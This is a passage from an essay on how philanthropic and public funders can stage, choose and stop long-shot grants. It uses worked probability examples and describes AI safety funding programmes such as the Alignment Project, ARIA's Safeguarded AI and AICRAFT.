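Paying a grant in stages helps only if the funder learns something between payments and uses it to decide what to give next. Equal annual payments made regardless of results only delay the spending. *.01% Fund* proposed seed grants of between $30,000 and $10 million, after which larger funders would take over if the early results strengthened the case. One commenter suggested making the analysis deeper and more expensive as the sums grew. Coefficient Giving similarly increased its support for a housing movement when the early activists turned out to be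 unexpectedly credible and influential.

### Who should choose

A committee protects a funder from one person's bad judgement, but it can also reject nearly every unusual idea. Suppose five experts review 100 unusual proposals, of which 5 are good. Each expert independently likes a good proposal 30% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time.

| Rule | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
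| A majority must agree | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| One supporter is enough | 4.2 | 21.5 |

The second rule funds about 25 more projects to gain 3.3 more good ones, or roughly 7 extra grants for each additional good one. That is worthwhile if a success is worth 50 grants and failures only waste money. But if the average bad project does even a sixth as much harm as a good one does good, the harm cancels the whole gain. One supporter should therefore be enough for a laboratory study, but not for a project that could backfire, because the unilateralist's curse applies there.

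Coefficient Giving's senior leaders formally approve grants, but they often defer to the staff who know a cause best, because requiring consensus tends to remove unusual ideas. Experienced staff can approve some grants quickly, and one grant took three days from proposal to approval. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a similar arrangement, in which programme directors keep "creative control" over whom they fund. They run programmes of £50 million to £80 million, and individual research teams can also apply for "opportunity seeds" of up to £500,000. Whoever champions a grant under these arrangements has to know the subject well, since nobody else is likely to catch a mistake.

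In regranting, a funder gives several people, called regrantors, budgets to hand out. They can find applicants whom a central office would never meet, and an applicant with a strange project needs to convince only one of them. But regrantors may favour their friends or projects they benefit from, so the funder should limit each budget and require regrantors to disclose their connections.

Choosing among eligible proposals by lottery avoids favouritism and costs little. It also lets the funder compare winners and losers fairly, because the two groups differ only by luck. HHMI's record would have been much easier to interpret if HHMI had chosen its scientists this way.

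Drawing lots among all proposals would waste what reviewers know, though. Suppose the quality of 30 proposals has a standard deviation of 1 and the reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 3. The top-ranked proposal is still expected to be 0.65 better than average. But if the funder can afford ten grants, the tenth-ranked proposal is expected to be only 0.03 better than the eleventh. A lottery among proposals close to the cut-off would therefore sacrifice almost no expected quality, as long as reviewers have already removed the dangerous ones.

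Clear goals and recorded forecasts make it possible to check later the judgement of whoever chooses the projects. The forecasts should be about early steps, whose results the funder can check. If a grant-maker estimates that each of 20 projects has a 30% chance of passing its first study, about 6 should pass. If at most one does, the forecasts were almost certainly too optimistic, because independent projects with those odds would do so badly less than 1% of the time.

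Many funders also limit the harm they are willing to risk. Coefficient Giving considers how much damage a badly misguided project could do, and looks for grants whose worst plausible case is acceptable. *.01% Fund* would have excluded projects with very large downside risks in expectation, which means weighting the harm by its probability. A vaccine experiment with a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a pandemic might pass the expected-harm test but fail the worst-case test, if the funder thinks that chance plausible enough to count. A limit on the worst case is safer when the probabilities are guesses, but applied strictly it can exclude almost any ambitious political campaign. It works better when the funder applies it to each stage separately. Growing the houseplant in a sealed laboratory could do little damage, and the funder can set a much stricter standard before anyone sells it.

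### Programmes for neglected AI safety ideas

AICRAFT has some of the shortest stages. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funds the project, and the company AE Studio runs it. The call for applications, which closed in March 2026, was for ideas that would otherwise go untested. It offered six researchers a two-week pilot each, with a team of engineers doing the work and the researcher contributing about two hours a week. Applicants mainly had to write a 500-word abstract, and AE Studio wanted people who could say what result they would look for within the two weeks. The most promising pilot may get another three months, and the others end without anyone having to decide to stop them.

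That is a cheap way to disprove an idea, but an idea that needs a month to show results will look like a failure after two weeks. The rate of false rejections could therefore be high. A successful pilot also wouldn't settle whether AICRAFT is heading in the right direction. One critic objected that armed forces want reliable AI in order to use it more aggressively, and a defender replied that armed forces will build it with or without safety researchers.

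Another DARPA programme, AI Forge, is less open to unsolicited ideas. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, a forum of government, industry and university members will fund university research on challenges that the forum defines in its own reports. GovSignals describes a pitch day, 12-month awards and a final demonstration.

The Alignment Project is much larger. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, started it in July 2025 with other governments, companies and philanthropists to fund research on making advanced AI do what people intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The total budget was £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

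Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first describe the problem in up to 500 words. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks improving their proposal with a research sponsor, and a panel independent of that sponsor makes the final assessment. Applicants with unusual ideas therefore get informed help from someone who doesn't make the decision. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on milestones. The guidance doesn't specify what research result would end a project early, so a team could meet every milestone even as the idea behind its work became less plausible.

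Part of the money comes from the companies whose products the research is meant to make safer. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million and said it would have no influence over the selection process. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* says OpenAI contributed because outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap".

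The project brings in people from neglected fields, including economists who study how rules and incentives could control AI systems. But its criteria also include feasibility and a strong track record, and the three projects it highlighted involve professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford and a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers. An unknown applicant with a one-in-a-million idea would probably not win funding. UK AISI had promised another round for the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year.

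ARIA is a rare public example of a funder stopping. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme had paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals for a single £18 million award. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the award. In an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), programme director David Dalrymple said he had come to expect that he would probably select nobody. Ordinary AI models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the abilities the winning team was supposed to develop. The award would therefore have added much less than originally expected, although nobody had found a flaw in the teams' work.

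Dalrymple admitted it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the process so late. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed. Funders can't rely on a colleague to ask that question, and a written rule would have prompted it sooner and saved the applicants some work.

ARIA still spends the money in stages. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for three to six teams, each receiving about £2.5 million to £3.5 million. The teams will build security software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break it. This is a demanding test of whether the software works, but it can't show whether safer software makes a catastrophe less likely. ARIA's related Scaling Trust programme funds work on how AI agents can deal with each other securely. It offers teams £100,000 to £3 million for 3 to 18 months,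 with possible renewal, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

The largest staged grant went to Resolution, a research organisation that uses AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Those conditions prevent Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use, but they don't test whether the research is working. Resolution says it would also count evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result, which is reasonable for science but makes failure harder to recognise. Coefficient Giving decided in six weeks and is the only funder so far, so no other funder has checked its judgement.

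### Signs that a long-shot budget is going wrong

People who run long shots have good reasons to change their goals, which makes it easy to disguise a failure as a change of goal. The houseplant's backers might start by promising to lower existential risk, later report that hospitals like the plant, and finally celebrate the attention it brought to clean air. ARIA, by contrast, changed its programme's goals openly. The new programme statement, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), gives the original aim, which included building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematically verified safeguards. It says that timely international agreement has become less likely, explains the move towards protecting critical systems, and links to the old version. A funder should still record that the programme gave up one of its original aims.

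Another bad sign is that a funder never stops a project. If each first study has a 50% chance of finding a fatal flaw, the chance that ten independent projects all pass is about 1 in 1,000. A funder with that record is either supporting much safer projects than it claims or ignoring what its studies find. The person who recommended a grant often decides whether to renew it, and may not want to admit a mistake. Someone else should make that decision, using stopping conditions that the funder wrote down before the first payment.

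A funder should also worry if applicants talk more about the stakes as their evidence gets weaker. Before the first study, the houseplant's expected risk reduction was one millionth. A pass would raise it to ten millionths and a fail would reduce it to zero, so the average over both results is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 millionth.

If good news can raise an honest estimate, bad news must be able to lower it. If the plant fails and the biologist still cites the size of the future to ask for the other $1.9 million, the funder should stop paying.
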